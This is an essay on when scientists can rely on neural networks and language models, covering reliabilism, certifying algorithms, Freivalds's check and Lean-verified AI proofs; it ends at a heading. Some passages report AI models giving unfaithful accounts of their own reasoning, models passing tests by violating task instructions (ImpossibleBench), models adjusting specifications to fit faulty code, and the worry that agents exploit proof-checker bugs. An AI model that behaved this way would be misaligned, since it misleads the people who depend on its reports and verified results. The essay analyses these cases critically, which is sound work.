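Scientists have good grounds for relying on instruments and on each other. In *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, Duede (2022) considers whether the same grounds could justify relying on deep neural networks (those with many layers), which include language models. Duede believes that scientists can be justified in relying on such networks, but argues that none of the four obvious kinds of justification already known to philosophers fits.

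The simplest evidence of reliability is a record of past success. Duede sets aside the record of deep learning in general, since nobody knows how many failed attempts to train a network went unreported. That leaves a particular network's record on examples it didn't see in training. Duede thinks this isn't enough evidence, partly because networks with equal test scores can behave differently in use, as D'Amour and colleagues showed. Also, many fields have so many possible kinds of rare case that one comes up quite often, and a test set will contain few of those kinds.

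The point about rare cases is only partly right. If the test cases are a random sample of the cases in actual use, the rule of three still applies, and its limit on the failure rate includes failures on rare cases. Rare cases become a problem when the mix of cases changes or when a single failure can do enormous damage. So Duede has shown that a good record isn't enough to establish reliability under new conditions, but it can still be good evidence of reliability under the old ones.

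Some instruments are reliable because of a physical process. A Geiger counter contains a gas with a voltage across it. Radiation knocks an electron off a gas atom, that electron frees more electrons, and the resulting avalanche produces a pulse of current. If the voltage is high enough, this happens every time. Users don't have to understand the process. Galileo kept improving his telescopes without knowing how lenses bend light, and alchemists used litmus to test for acids centuries before modern chemistry. Once people have found the conditions in which such an instrument works, they can count on the same process to occur whenever those conditions hold.

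According to Duede, a neural network's output, by contrast, depends on a mathematical function learned in training. The computer is a physical object, but no physical law connects that function to whatever the scientist is studying. Žliobaitė (2025), in *AI in Science*, describes the consequences for measurement, for example when scientists use networks to infer a physical property from an image. The designer of a conventional instrument decides in advance how its reading should depend on the quantity being measured. A network learns that relation from its training data, so separately trained networks can measure the same quantity in systematically different ways.

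Calibration also proves less for a network. If a mercury thermometer is right at 0 and at 100 degrees, we can trust it at 50, because mercury expands almost evenly. A network that is right about two images might still be wrong about one that looks to us like something in between.

Other instruments are reliable because people understand the procedure they carry out. Duede's main example is the computer simulation, but the same is true of numerical libraries. We can trust a routine that computes exponentials because mathematicians know why its polynomial is close to the right value, and for which inputs. Duede agrees with Frigg and Reiss that it doesn't matter much if a calculation is too long to check, as long as its principles are sound and someone could in theory do it by hand. Scientists know every multiplication in a neural network but not the principle behind them, so they can't work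 out when that principle applies.

Duede thinks human experts are reliable because they have good reasons for their claims, which other experts can examine. A physicist may believe a theorem because the mathematician who proved it is well regarded and other mathematicians have reviewed the proof. But these are only reasons to think a good proof exists. If nobody had one, the mathematician's reputation wouldn't support the theorem. Duede is willing to suppose networks have reasons for their outputs, but argues that nobody can examine them. The methods available in 2022 could estimate how an output would change if the input changed slightly, but we judge a colleague's argument by examining the reasons for it, not by estimating how the colleague would have answered a slightly different question.

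Duede concludes that scientists need a new kind of justification, and hopes to find it by experimenting on the networks themselves, much as scientists experiment on nature.

### Looking inside a model, and asking it why

Duede saw no good reason to believe that networks contain general rules that people could understand, but researchers have since found such rules in some small ones. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small network did addition in which the count starts again at zero after 112. It had learned to treat each number as a rotation and to combine the rotations using trigonometric identities. Anyone who knows this can explain why the network gets its sums right, just as they could for a conventional routine.

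Large language models are much harder to understand. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the total, another computed the last digit, 5, and combining the two results gave 95. This is progress, but it explains only one skill in one model. A biologist can't use it to judge when the model's claims about proteins are likely to be right, whereas we do have that sort of knowledge about the exponential routine.

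The researchers also asked the model how it had got the answer. It described the method children learn at school, which is to add the 6 and the 9 and carry the 1. That is a good reason to believe that 36 + 59 = 95, but it isn't how the model did the sum.

Models now often write pages of reasoning before they answer, and this example shows that a reader can use that reasoning in two ways. One is to check it as an argument, just as a mathematician can check a proof without knowing anything about the person or model that wrote it. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, points out that science already treats people this way. The justification scientists publish doesn't have to resemble the thoughts that led them to the claim, but others must be able to examine it. When a model supplies a complete argument that others can check, Duede's objection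 no longer applies to the claim it supports.

The other use is to predict what the model will do next time, which requires the stated reasons to be the real ones. In another 2025 study, Anthropic researchers added hints about the answers to multiple-choice questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint only about 25 per cent of the time. Newer models may mention hints more often, but a reader can't tell from the reasoning alone.

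Some claims also rest on more evidence than any stated argument can include. A model that searches 400 papers and picks out 12 can give a sensible reason for each choice, but the biologist would have to read the other 388 to confirm that they didn't matter.

### When one mistake outweighs many successes

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed in 2018 that scientists can be justified in believing a program's results without seeing inside it. They called their view computational reliabilism. They kept Goldman's idea that a reliable process justifies belief, and looked for evidence of reliability outside the program. According to Koskinen, this evidence included formal checks of the program, tests of its robustness, its past successes and failures, and the knowledge of experts.

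Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, sorts this evidence into three groups: how well the program performs technically, how sound the science built into it is, and how well its results survive replication, trials and debate. A high score in the first group can hide a failure in the second. Durán's example is a network that supposedly recognised criminals from photographs of their faces with about 95 per cent accuracy. The network included no concept of criminality or theory of its causes, and its results showed only that the faces in one set of photographs resembled those in another.

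The second group is also the hardest to apply to a general-purpose language model. The programmers of a climate model choose which physical laws to include, and other scientists can criticise that choice, but nobody chooses which theory of proteins goes into a language model.

Paul Humphreys, who introduced the idea of epistemic opacity, objected in a 2020 lecture to any theory of reliability based on the share of correct outputs. Suppose a face-recognition program correctly identifies 9,999 suspects and then places an innocent person at the scene of a murder. Its success rate has only fallen from 100 to 99.99 per cent, but Humphreys thinks we should stop regarding it as reliable because the error is so serious.

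It isn't obvious why one error should count for so much. If the reason is the harm it does, engineers already treat that as a matter of safety, separate from reliability. Avižienis and colleagues define safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences, so they could call the program reliable but unsafe and refuse to use it.

However, a strange error can also change what we think of the earlier successes, even if it does no harm. Durán mentions a network that was supposed to tell huskies from wolves but had learned to detect snow in the background. Labeling one husky in the snow as a wolf hurts nobody, but the mistake suggests that the network also got its earlier answers from the snow and will be wrong about most huskies in winter. The success rate was a poor guide to reliability because detecting snow happened to give the right answers on the test photographs.

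Durán replies by distinguishing possible causes of such an error. It may be random, which Durán recommends checking by running the program again under similar conditions. If the same error returns, it is almost certainly systematic. Or the conditions may have changed, as they did for facial recognition programs when people began wearing masks during the pandemic. In that case, we should suspend judgement of the program until the old conditions return or its developers adapt it.

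In other cases, people had the wrong evidence for the program's reliability, as with the supposed criminals, and they should replace that evidence when they find better. In still others, they had overlooked something. NarxCare, a system that American doctors use to assess the risk of drug misuse, flagged a patient because her pets' prescriptions were in her name. Here Durán relies on doctors and researchers to examine the critical cases and decide whether the system still deserves their confidence.

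These rules are sensible, but the first needs more care with language models. If a model recommends a dangerous dose in one answer out of five, a second run will look fine 80 per cent of the time even though the danger remains, so it may take more runs to see the error again.

The rule about changed conditions brings back the generality problem. Any tool is perfectly reliable if we can exclude each case after the tool fails on it. "Reliable except for masked faces" is useful because we can see the mask before we run the program. But people learned of the exception in "reliable except for people whose pets take medicine" from the mistake itself.

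Specified software can fail in the same way. Durán's example is the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch in 1996. Its navigation software, which came from the older Ariane 4, tried to store a number for the rocket's horizontal speed in 16 bits, but the number was larger than 32,767, the most that fits. Durán treats this as a rare error in a system with a good record, but whether it was rare depends on which flights we count. The software had worked on every Ariane 4, and this was the first flight of an Ariane 5. But unlike the users of a language model, the engineers could have found the problem without a flight, by comparing the limit in the code with the speed they expected.

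### Colleagues have no specification either

It may seem unfair to expect more of a language model than of a human biologist. Nobody has written a specification for a biologist either, and we can't follow what happens in a biologist's brain, yet other scientists ask one what is known about a protein and act on the answer.

The ability to explain a conclusion separates human experts from AI models less clearly now than it did in 2022. Models can also give arguments, and people can't always say what led them to a conclusion. An experienced radiologist, for example, may sense that something is wrong with a scan before being able to point to it.

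Koskinen's main reply is about responsibility. Members of a large research team have to trust each other because they can't check everything their colleagues do, and often lack the expertise to try. Koskinen means more by trust than expecting good results. A colleague who invents data betrays us, rather than just disappointing us as a broken thermometer would, because the colleague was responsible for telling the truth. Scientists can also use an instrument they don't understand, as long as someone else understands it and takes responsibility for it. But Koskinen argues that not even the developers of a neural network understand it well enough to take full responsibility for what it does.

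This argument identifies something that a success rate leaves out. A scientist who could lose a career for inventing data has a reason not to invent any, even when nobody is checking. But the argument is about who answers for mistakes, and it doesn't show that a model makes more of them. People also take responsibility for using things that nobody understands. Doctors had seen that aspirin relieves pain, so they prescribed it for about 70 years before anyone discovered how it works. A biologist who checks a model's summary and signs it can be responsible for its claims, though only to the extent that the biologist checked them.

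Koskinen also replies to the point about brains. Scientists don't accept someone's hidden thought processes as a justification. Historians, for example, don't take people's recollections at face value, because they know how memory goes wrong. Researchers have had a long time to learn typical human errors and develop ways to catch them, but neural networks make errors that no person would. Koskinen describes a small printed patch of psychedelic colours that makes image classifiers label a picture as a toaster, whatever else is in it.

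Users can become more familiar with a model's errors over time, however. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, points out that a clock that is always ten minutes fast is useful to an owner who knows about it, because the error is constant. Iizuka noticed that ChatGPT often mistranslated philosophical terms into Japanese. For example, it translated "defeat", which has a technical meaning in the theory of knowledge, as losing a contest or a lawsuit. A translator who has noticed this can correct it every time. Users may even learn a model's tendencies faster than a person's, because millions of people use the same model and can share what they find. They can also ask it the same question repeatedly, which would be rude to do to a colleague.

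Readers can also filter out errors one at a time. In Iizuka's simple example, 60 per cent of a model's statements are true, and a reader who judges each one is right 90 per cent of the time. If the reader believes only the statements that seem true, the share of true beliefs is:

*(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) ≈ 0.93*

So an unreliable source and a good reader can make a fairly reliable process, but the result depends on how well the reader spots false statements. If the reader still accepts 90 per cent of true statements but catches only half of the false ones, the share of accepted statements that are true falls to about 0.73. Iizuka warns that we don't yet know whether the skills people use to notice human errors work on machines. Models write false sentences as fluently as true ones, and a new version may not behave like the old one.

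We can also predict people's abilities, not just their known mistakes. Anyone who can solve differential equations can almost certainly add fractions, since people learn fractions first. This lets us trust colleagues with tasks we have never seen them do. Such inferences are riskier with a language model, which may do research-level mathematics but struggle to use a program that an office worker finds easy.

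### Two meanings or one?

Someone who says a language model isn't reliable "in the way that a calculator is" could mean that "reliable" has two meanings. The best argument for this is that the success rate on open-ended work depends on who judges it. Suppose two competent biologists read the same 200 protein summaries, and one finds 190 fit to use while the other finds 150. If they disagree only about what a summary is for, neither has made a mistake, and the model has two success rates, whereas if two people disagree about whether a calculator got 190 or 150 sums right, at least one has made a mistake.

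"Reliable" may still mean the same thing in both cases. A tall child is shorter than a tall building, but "tall" has the same meaning for both, relative to different standards. "Reliable" could likewise mean "usually succeeds by the standard that applies". Avižienis and colleagues' definition already fits this reading, since it refers to the system's function and allows for disputes about what that function is. If so, the biologists' disagreement shows that they need to state their standard before they quote a number.

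The person might instead mean that "reliable" has one meaning but that we judge it on different evidence in each case. Norman's clairvoyance is the best argument for this view, because it separates being reliable from having a reason to think so. A routine and a model could both fail on one request in 10,000. We might know the routine's failure rate from a proof that covers all but a few inputs, while for the model we would have to rely on a long run of tests and hope that the next request resembled them. The two would still be equally reliable, despite the difference in evidence.

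Finally, the person could mean that the same success rate supports different conclusions about untested cases. Suppose an adding circuit and a neural network have each done 3,000 sums with numbers below 1,000 without an error. Both now have to add two 12-digit numbers. An engineer who has tested the circuit's parts and connections knows that it will get this sum right unless the hardware breaks. The network's record doesn't give that assurance, because the new sum is unlike any in the test.

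This difference would remain even if we knew both success rates for certain, so it doesn't come only from the engineer knowing more about the circuit. If each got exactly 99.9 per cent of everyday sums right, we could trace the circuit's errors to a faulty component and work out which other sums it would get wrong. For the network, we would know how often to expect an error but not on which sums.

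This argument favours tools whose workings people understand, and a specification alone doesn't provide that understanding. Ariane 4's navigation software was conventional code with a good record, but its engineers still drew the wrong conclusion about a new rocket. People can now explain why Nanda and colleagues' small network works, even though it learned its method from data. A specification adds a definite statement of the right result for the untested case, so someone who understands the tool can work out whether it will produce that result.

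## Can a specified checker make unspecified output trustworthy?

We can sometimes rely on a tool's results without understanding the tool, by checking each result. For example, we can confirm by substitution that −1 solves x³ − x = 0, whether the number came from an algorithm proved correct, a neural network or a lucky guess.

A result checker is a procedure that tests one output against a specification without assuming that the output's source is trustworthy. The computer scientists Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan drew wide attention to the idea in 1989. Result checkers suit language models because checking requires a specification of the task but not of the model.

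### Programs that prove their answers

*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) describes a bug in LEDA, Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher's software library. LEDA had declared that a certain graph, which is a set of points with lines joining some of them, could not be drawn without lines crossing. In 1993, a researcher sent Mehlhorn and Näher the graph and a drawing of it with no crossings. The algorithm was known to be correct, but the programmer had made a mistake in implementing it, and Mehlhorn and Näher needed some days to find it.

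They decided that a program should return a witness along with its yes or no. A witness is easily checked evidence that this particular answer is right, and an algorithm that returns one is called a certifying algorithm. If the graph can be drawn without crossings, the witness describes how. If it can't, the witness is one of two small patterns that the graph contains, such as five points that are all joined to one another. The user has to understand why that pattern forces a crossing, but not the much harder theorem that every graph that can't be drawn without crossings contains one of the two patterns.

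Euclid's method for the greatest common divisor needs only a small addition to become certifying. Given 48 and 18, the extended version returns 6 together with the numbers −1 and 3. We check that 6 divides both 48 and 18, and that:

*(−1 × 48) + (3 × 18) = 6*

Any number that divides both 48 and 18 also divides the left-hand side, so it divides 6 and can't be larger than 6. This proves the answer even if the program that found it is full of mistakes.

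A witness can also show that no better answer exists. Suppose a chess club has four players, and Ben, Carl, and Dina are each willing to play only Anna, who will play any of them. A program reports that the club can hold only one game at a time. Its witness is Anna's name, since every possible game involves her. McConnell and colleagues describe an algorithm that finds a more general witness of this kind for any number of players.

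A wrong answer has no valid witness, so a correct checker rejects it even when the program that produced it is faulty. The checker can also test every run, whereas ordinary testing needs inputs whose answers are already known. But each check covers only one answer, while a proof that a program is correct covers all its inputs in advance. Also, for many problems nobody has found a suitable witness.

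Blum and Kannan mostly considered ordinary programs, which supply no witness. Their checkers can instead run the program on further inputs. Suppose a program reports that two graphs are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. The checker picks one of the two at random, shuffles its labels, and runs the program to compare the result with the first graph. If the two graphs are different, a correct program reports a match only when the checker picked the first. If they aren't, nothing in the shuffled graph shows which one it came from, so the program gives the expected answer only half the time. Over 20 rounds, the chance that a false report passes is less than one in a million.

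### Checking a matrix product

A matrix is a table of numbers. To multiply matrices A and B, we multiply the matching numbers in each row of A and each column of B, then add the results. Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The top left entry of the product is 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 19, and the whole product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50).

Suppose a language model is asked to multiply two matrices, A and B, and answers with a matrix C whose rows are (19, 22) and (43, 51). The last entry is wrong. In the 1970s, the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to catch such errors without multiplying the matrices again. The checker picks a random list r of zeros and ones and multiplies both sides of the claim AB = C by it. It computes Br first and then A(Br), which avoids computing AB. If A(Br) and Cr differ, C is wrong.

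With r = (0, 1), for example, Br is (6, 8) and A(Br) is (22, 50), but Cr is (22, 51), which exposes the error. With r = (1, 0), both sides are (19, 43), because the zero hides the column that contains the mistake. There are only four possible lists here:

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | missed |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | missed |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | caught |
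| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | caught |

No wrong matrix can do better than this. If C is wrong, at least one entry is off by some amount d. Take any list r and switch the digit that multiplies this entry from 0 to 1 or back. The difference between Cr and A(Br) in that row changes by d, so it can't be zero both times. The lists therefore form pairs, and at least one list in each pair catches the error. A wrong C survives a round with a probability of at most 1/2, and it survives 20 independent rounds with a probability of at most:

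*2⁻²⁰ = 1/1,048,576*

The check also takes less computation than the multiplication it verifies. Multiplying two matrices, each with 1,000 rows and columns, by the method taught in school takes a billion multiplications, while 20 rounds of the check take at most 60 million.

As with the Miller–Rabin test, this limit doesn't depend on which errors are common. If a model gets nine products out of ten wrong, at most about nine in every million accepted products would be wrong after 20 rounds. The user would have to ask about ten times for each right answer, so the model's poor reliability slows the user down but hardly affects the answers they keep.

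All this assumes exact arithmetic. With floating-point numbers, rounding can make the two sides differ slightly, so the checker has to tolerate small differences, and a small enough error will pass.

### A small program that judges long proofs

A proof is a witness for a theorem, but long proofs are hard for people to check. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one in which every step has been checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Mathematicians usually leave this checking to a proof assistant. CompCert's developers used Rocq, but the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians is Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013.

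Lean treats a statement as a kind of object and a proof as an object of that kind. A proof of "P and Q" is a pair that contains a proof of P followed by a proof of Q. To prove that "P and Q" implies "Q and P", we write a function that reverses such a pair. A small part of Lean, the kernel, checks that the function always returns the right kind of object. If we forgot to reverse the pair, the kernel would reject the proof, because it would find a proof of P where the statement requires a proof of Q.

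The search for a proof happens outside the kernel. A person or a language model can use any method and fail many times before finding a proof. The reliability of that person or model affects how long the search takes and how much it costs, but not whether an accepted proof is valid, provided that the kernel works correctly.

The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows how much work AI can now do under this arrangement. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Andrew Wiles, partly with Richard Taylor, had proved it by 1995, but nobody had written a complete formal proof. In September 2026, Anthropic announced one that its AI agents had written in 11 days. Hales gives its length as 13 million lines. By comparison, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 years of work and has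 about 500,000 lines.

According to Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, the agents followed an exposition of the proof from 1995, while Buzzard had been formalising a more modern proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) recounts that Anthropic asked Buzzard for an opinion of the code, but the code used up all the memory on Buzzard's computer. Buzzard declined to comment on the result until Anthropic had lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, on which the code compiled.

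People already knew a proof of Fermat's theorem. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released new proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about how much arithmetic certain calculations need. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger matrices, both are sums of very many products. The minus signs in the determinant allow a shortcut, and the conjecture is that the permanent has no comparably fast one.

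Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports how much arithmetic Anthropic's proof shows to be necessary. For a matrix with n rows, the number of additions and multiplications must grow at least as fast as:

*n^(k × (ln n)^(1/3))*

Here k is a fixed positive number. The exponent keeps growing with n, so the total eventually exceeds every fixed power of n, even n¹⁰⁰. OpenAI's proof gives a slightly lower figure that also eventually exceeds every fixed power.

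Claude wrote the proof, the paper and the Lean code. According to 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, a report for a Chinese science newspaper, no mathematician had checked the whole argument by hand when the news appeared. Aaronson nevertheless writes that the Lean code certifies both proofs to a standard well above what mathematics journals normally require. Duede's physicist took a mathematician's reputation as a reason to think that a good proof existed. With a formal proof, nobody needs to rely on Claude's reputation, because anyone with a large enough computer can check the proof itself.

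### When the checker has a bug

A bug in the kernel could let a false proof through. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that for many years people found very few such bugs in Lean. Then AI models became good at finding them, and discoveries in Lean and other proof assistants spiked briefly in 2026. Some people also began to worry that an AI agent asked to prove a hard theorem might look for a kernel bug instead. Breitner, who works on Lean, has not seen an agent try this unless somebody told it to.

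The worry is still reasonable. Monniaux and Boulmé thought it very unlikely that CompCert's developers had accidentally proved something false through a Coq bug. That argument is weaker for a system trained to get proofs accepted that can make millions of attempts.

Lean's developers responded by encouraging more checkers. Lean can export a proof in a raw form that other people's programs can check, and Breitner counts 36 such checkers in a public comparison. A false proof would go undetected only if it passed every checker that people ran on it. Breitner also wrote a checker, con-leche, that comes with a proof of its own correctness.

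On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture related to how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. The same day, Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 of its files had compiled and that Lean's kernel had rejected none of them. Nanoda, a separately written checker, accepted the exported proof in under 28 minutes.

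Sutherland also listed the proof's assumptions. Lean lets a user declare any statement an axiom and use it without proof, so someone could "prove" the Riemann hypothesis in one line by assuming it. Alpöge's main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result. By then, several more checkers had accepted the proof. Two of them, con-leche and con-ron, have been proved never to accept a false theorem if set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is consistent. As with CompCert, people still have to trust the hardware and anything else the checker's correctness proof assumes.

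### Proving the wrong statement

No kernel can tell whether the formal statement says what its author meant. Buzzard's example on Xena is a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right:

*For all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.*

In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This kind of mistake does limited harm, because nobody will be able to prove the statement, and someone will eventually ask why.

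A statement that is too easy to prove is more dangerous. The twin prime conjecture says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do. Suppose someone writes instead that for every number N there are primes p and q, both larger than N, that differ by at most 2. Here p and q can be the same prime, so the statement follows from the theorem that there are infinitely many primes. Lean would accept the proof, which would be valid but wouldn't prove the twin prime conjecture.

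People can usually find such mistakes by reading the statement, which is much shorter than the proof. For the Riemann hypothesis, the statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts in number theory had checked it. The Lean and Mathlib communities put that statement in a separate file and used two programs to confirm that it was exactly what Alpöge had proved, so nobody had to read the proof's 17 million lines to find out.

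Reading the statement can also take a lot of work. The company Axiom Math recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of a large class of symmetries. To understand the statement, a reader needs about 5,600 lines of definitions from a library that AI wrote. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups on the list. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it.

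That is good evidence against some mistakes. If a definition described the wrong group, a real one would be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false. But if a definition were so loose that it covered extra groups, the theorem would still be true, only weaker than mathematicians think.

Sometimes the formal statement isn't meant to match the paper's main theorem. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. Buzzard reports that in about 38 of these cases, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that Lean had checked the main theorem in these cases, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" might easily assume it had.

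Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, welcome the idea of formalising mathematics on a large scale, but they are deeply concerned by calls to do it as fast as possible. They think a badly run effort would probably do lasting damage. For example, mathematicians build new definitions on old ones, so a mistaken definition in a shared library could change the meaning of thousands of later theorems without invalidating any of their proofs.

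### When a model writes the specification

Most programs have no formal specification, and a developer might ask a language model to write one. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests how well this works, especially when the program is wrong.

The researchers took 500 problems from programming contests, each described in ordinary language, and collected 1,403 C programs that people had written to solve them, of which 500 were correct and 903 were faulty. They gave each description and program to GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-pro, without revealing whether the program was correct, and asked for a formal specification. They then used a tool called Frama-C to try to prove that the program satisfied the specification. If the program is faulty and the specification captures the description, the proof should fail.

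Suppose the description asks for the largest of three numbers, but the faulty program returns the larger of the first two. A faithful specification requires the result to be one of the three numbers and at least as large as each of them, so the program fails. Wang and colleagues call a specification "weak" if it is too loose to expose the fault, for example if it only requires the result to be one of the three numbers. They call it "misled" if it describes what the faulty program does, for example by requiring the larger of the first two numbers, so the program passes that specification too.

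To sort the specifications automatically, they ran each one on up to 40 test cases and recorded which of the program's right and wrong outputs it accepted. The results for the 903 faulty programs were:

| Model | Valid syntax | Judged correct | Faulty program passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 490 | 222 (24.6%) | 83 (9.2%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 727 | 235 (26.0%) | 33 (3.7%) |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 513 | 219 (24.3%) | 69 (7.6%) |

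Only about a quarter of the faulty programs received a correct specification. Many of the other specifications weren't valid in the formal language, and others made the proof fail for the wrong reason, so fewer than three quarters of the faulty programs passed. For every model, more of the specifications that let a faulty program pass were misled than weak. For GPT-5.5, 27 out of 33 were misled.

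The method may also undercount correct specifications from GPT-5.5, which wrote complicated ones that the tests often couldn't classify. In a sample of 50, people judged 15 of its specifications correct, while the automatic method found only seven.

For a developer, what matters is how much a pass is worth. With GPT-5.5's specifications, Frama-C verified 25.2 per cent of the correct programs and 3.7 per cent of the faulty ones. If half of a developer's programs were faulty, the share of correct programs among those that passed would be:

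*25.2 / (25.2 + 3.7) ≈ 0.87*

About 13 per cent of the "formally verified" programs would be wrong, or about 39 per cent with GPT-5.4-mini's specifications. If the specifications were faithful and Frama-C worked properly, none would be wrong.

Wang and colleagues got better results with an informal method, HoarePrompt, on 557 of the same programs. In HoarePrompt, a model reasons about the code in ordinary language and then judges whether it is correct. With GPT-5.5, the method accepted 87.5 per cent of the correct programs and 6.4 per cent of the faulty ones. By the same calculation, about 93 per cent of the accepted programs would be correct. A rigorous check against a doubtful specification can therefore be weaker evidence of correctness than a good informal judgement.

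Letting models revise their specifications after seeing Frama-C's response raised the overall share of correct specifications for faulty programs from 25 to 29 per cent, but it didn't help GPT-5.5. When a proof fails, either the program or the specification may be wrong, and a model that assumes it is the specification will change it to fit the program. On Turner's account, the model would then be treating the specification as a theory about the program.

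Wang and colleagues switched off the models' extended reasoning, and newer models may do better. But contest problems are unusually clear, and the programs averaged only 33 lines. Writing a large program from a vague request is harder.

### Passing the tests without doing the task

Programmers more often rely on unit tests, each of which runs a small part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Together, the tests are a partial specification. If every test of an adding program uses numbers below 57, a program that computes Kripke's quaddition passes them all, and so does a program that only looks up each expected answer in a table.

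A human programmer, who usually knows what the tests are for, would rarely write such a table. But developers often train language models by rewarding code that passes tests, and the reward is the same however the code passes them. In a 2025 benchmark called ImpossibleBench, Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini altered the tests for real software tasks so that code could pass only by violating the written instructions. In one version of the benchmark, GPT-5 passed the tests on 76 per cent of the tasks. Some of these passes may be innocent, since a programmer who finds a conflict might reasonably believe the tests. But a user who looked only at the test results would have thought the tasks were done.

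Keeping the tests secret or choosing inputs at random makes a table of answers useless, but it doesn't make random testing as strong as Freivalds's check. A wrong matrix product fails that check for at least half of the possible lists, however small the mistake, so a few rounds are enough. A wrong program may fail on only one input in a billion, and a thousand random tests will almost certainly miss the error.

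Developers can also add partial checks to less formal tasks. Stoica and colleagues mention a car dealer's chatbot that agreed to sell a customer a recent Chevrolet for one dollar. They suggest a rule that any offer must be above a minimum price. A program can enforce that rule on every offer, whatever the customer has persuaded the chatbot to write. But it would not block a full-price offer that described an engine the car doesn't have.

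## What does this mean for relying on AI research output?

One argument for leaving research to AI models starts from the pocket calculator:

1. People gave up long division to calculators, and this did no harm because calculators are reliable.
2. AI research tools are reliable, or soon will be.
3. So people can give up research skills to AI tools, and this will do no harm either.

The argument connects calculators and AI research tools only through the word "reliable". If the word means something different in each premise, the conclusion doesn't follow.

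### What each premise needs

In the first premise, "reliable" means that a calculator gives the right quotient, to its stated precision, for any two numbers in its range. The maker can test this against the definition of division, and the result holds for everyone who buys the same type of calculator.

The evidence for the second premise consists of success rates, which depend on the mix of tasks and on who judged the results.

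If both premises use "reliable" in the sense that applies to a calculator, the second means that AI tools give the right answer to any research question in their range. Nobody has shown this, and much research has no defined right answer to test against.

If "reliable" instead means "usually right" in both premises, the first is doubtful. Suppose a calculator got one division in 100 wrong, unpredictably, and showed a plausible number each time. A pharmacist who used it to work out 50 doses a day would get a wrong one every two days on average. Pharmacists could still use it, but they would have to check every answer by multiplying back, so they could not have given up arithmetic.

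Someone who has forgotten long division can still see that a calculator answer of £300 for a third of £100 is wrong. But judging a literature review takes the same skills as writing one, such as reading papers critically and knowing what is missing. If people lose those skills, they also lose their means of checking the AI tool.

### When the success rate is high enough

A defender of the argument can reasonably reply that a high enough measured success rate is sufficient, whatever produces it. On this view, calculators did no harm because they made far fewer mistakes than people with pencils. If an AI tool's conclusions hold up 99 per cent of the time and a human researcher's 90 per cent, we should prefer the tool, even without a specification or an explanation of how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin on the same basis. This reply removes the argument's ambiguity, because both premises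 now use "reliable" to mean having a high measured success rate.

This reply is correct for some research. If a laboratory regularly measures whether a model's predicted protein structures are right, it doesn't matter much that nobody can explain the predictions. Models already do very well on clearly defined work. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people tested on METR's coding and optimisation tasks.

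A model's measured failure rate depends on how many of its flaws readers notice. Suppose 5 per cent of a model's literature reviews have a serious flaw. Expert readers who notice 90 per cent of the flaws will record a failure rate of 4.5 per cent. Years later, readers who have stopped writing reviews themselves notice only 20 per cent of the flaws and record a failure rate of 1 per cent. The model hasn't changed, but it now looks good enough to rely on without checking.

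Some failures will be discovered even without expert readers. A drug that doesn't work will fail in a clinical trial, though perhaps after years and at great expense. Other failures may never be discovered, for example when a laboratory drops a promising line of work because of a flawed review.

After calculators arrived, most people stopped doing long division, while numerical analysts went on studying how computers divide. The defender can add that AI also requires only a few specialists to keep the old skills, but checking AI output takes many more of them. When Zimmermann tested a sine routine on every single-precision input, the result served everyone who used that version of the library. An expert who checks one protein summary learns little about whether the next one leaves something out, so the amount of expert work grows with the amount of AI output unless experts can find a check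 that covers many outputs at once.

So the reply holds for open-ended research only if the success rate is high and someone can keep measuring it.

### How often agents succeed at research tasks

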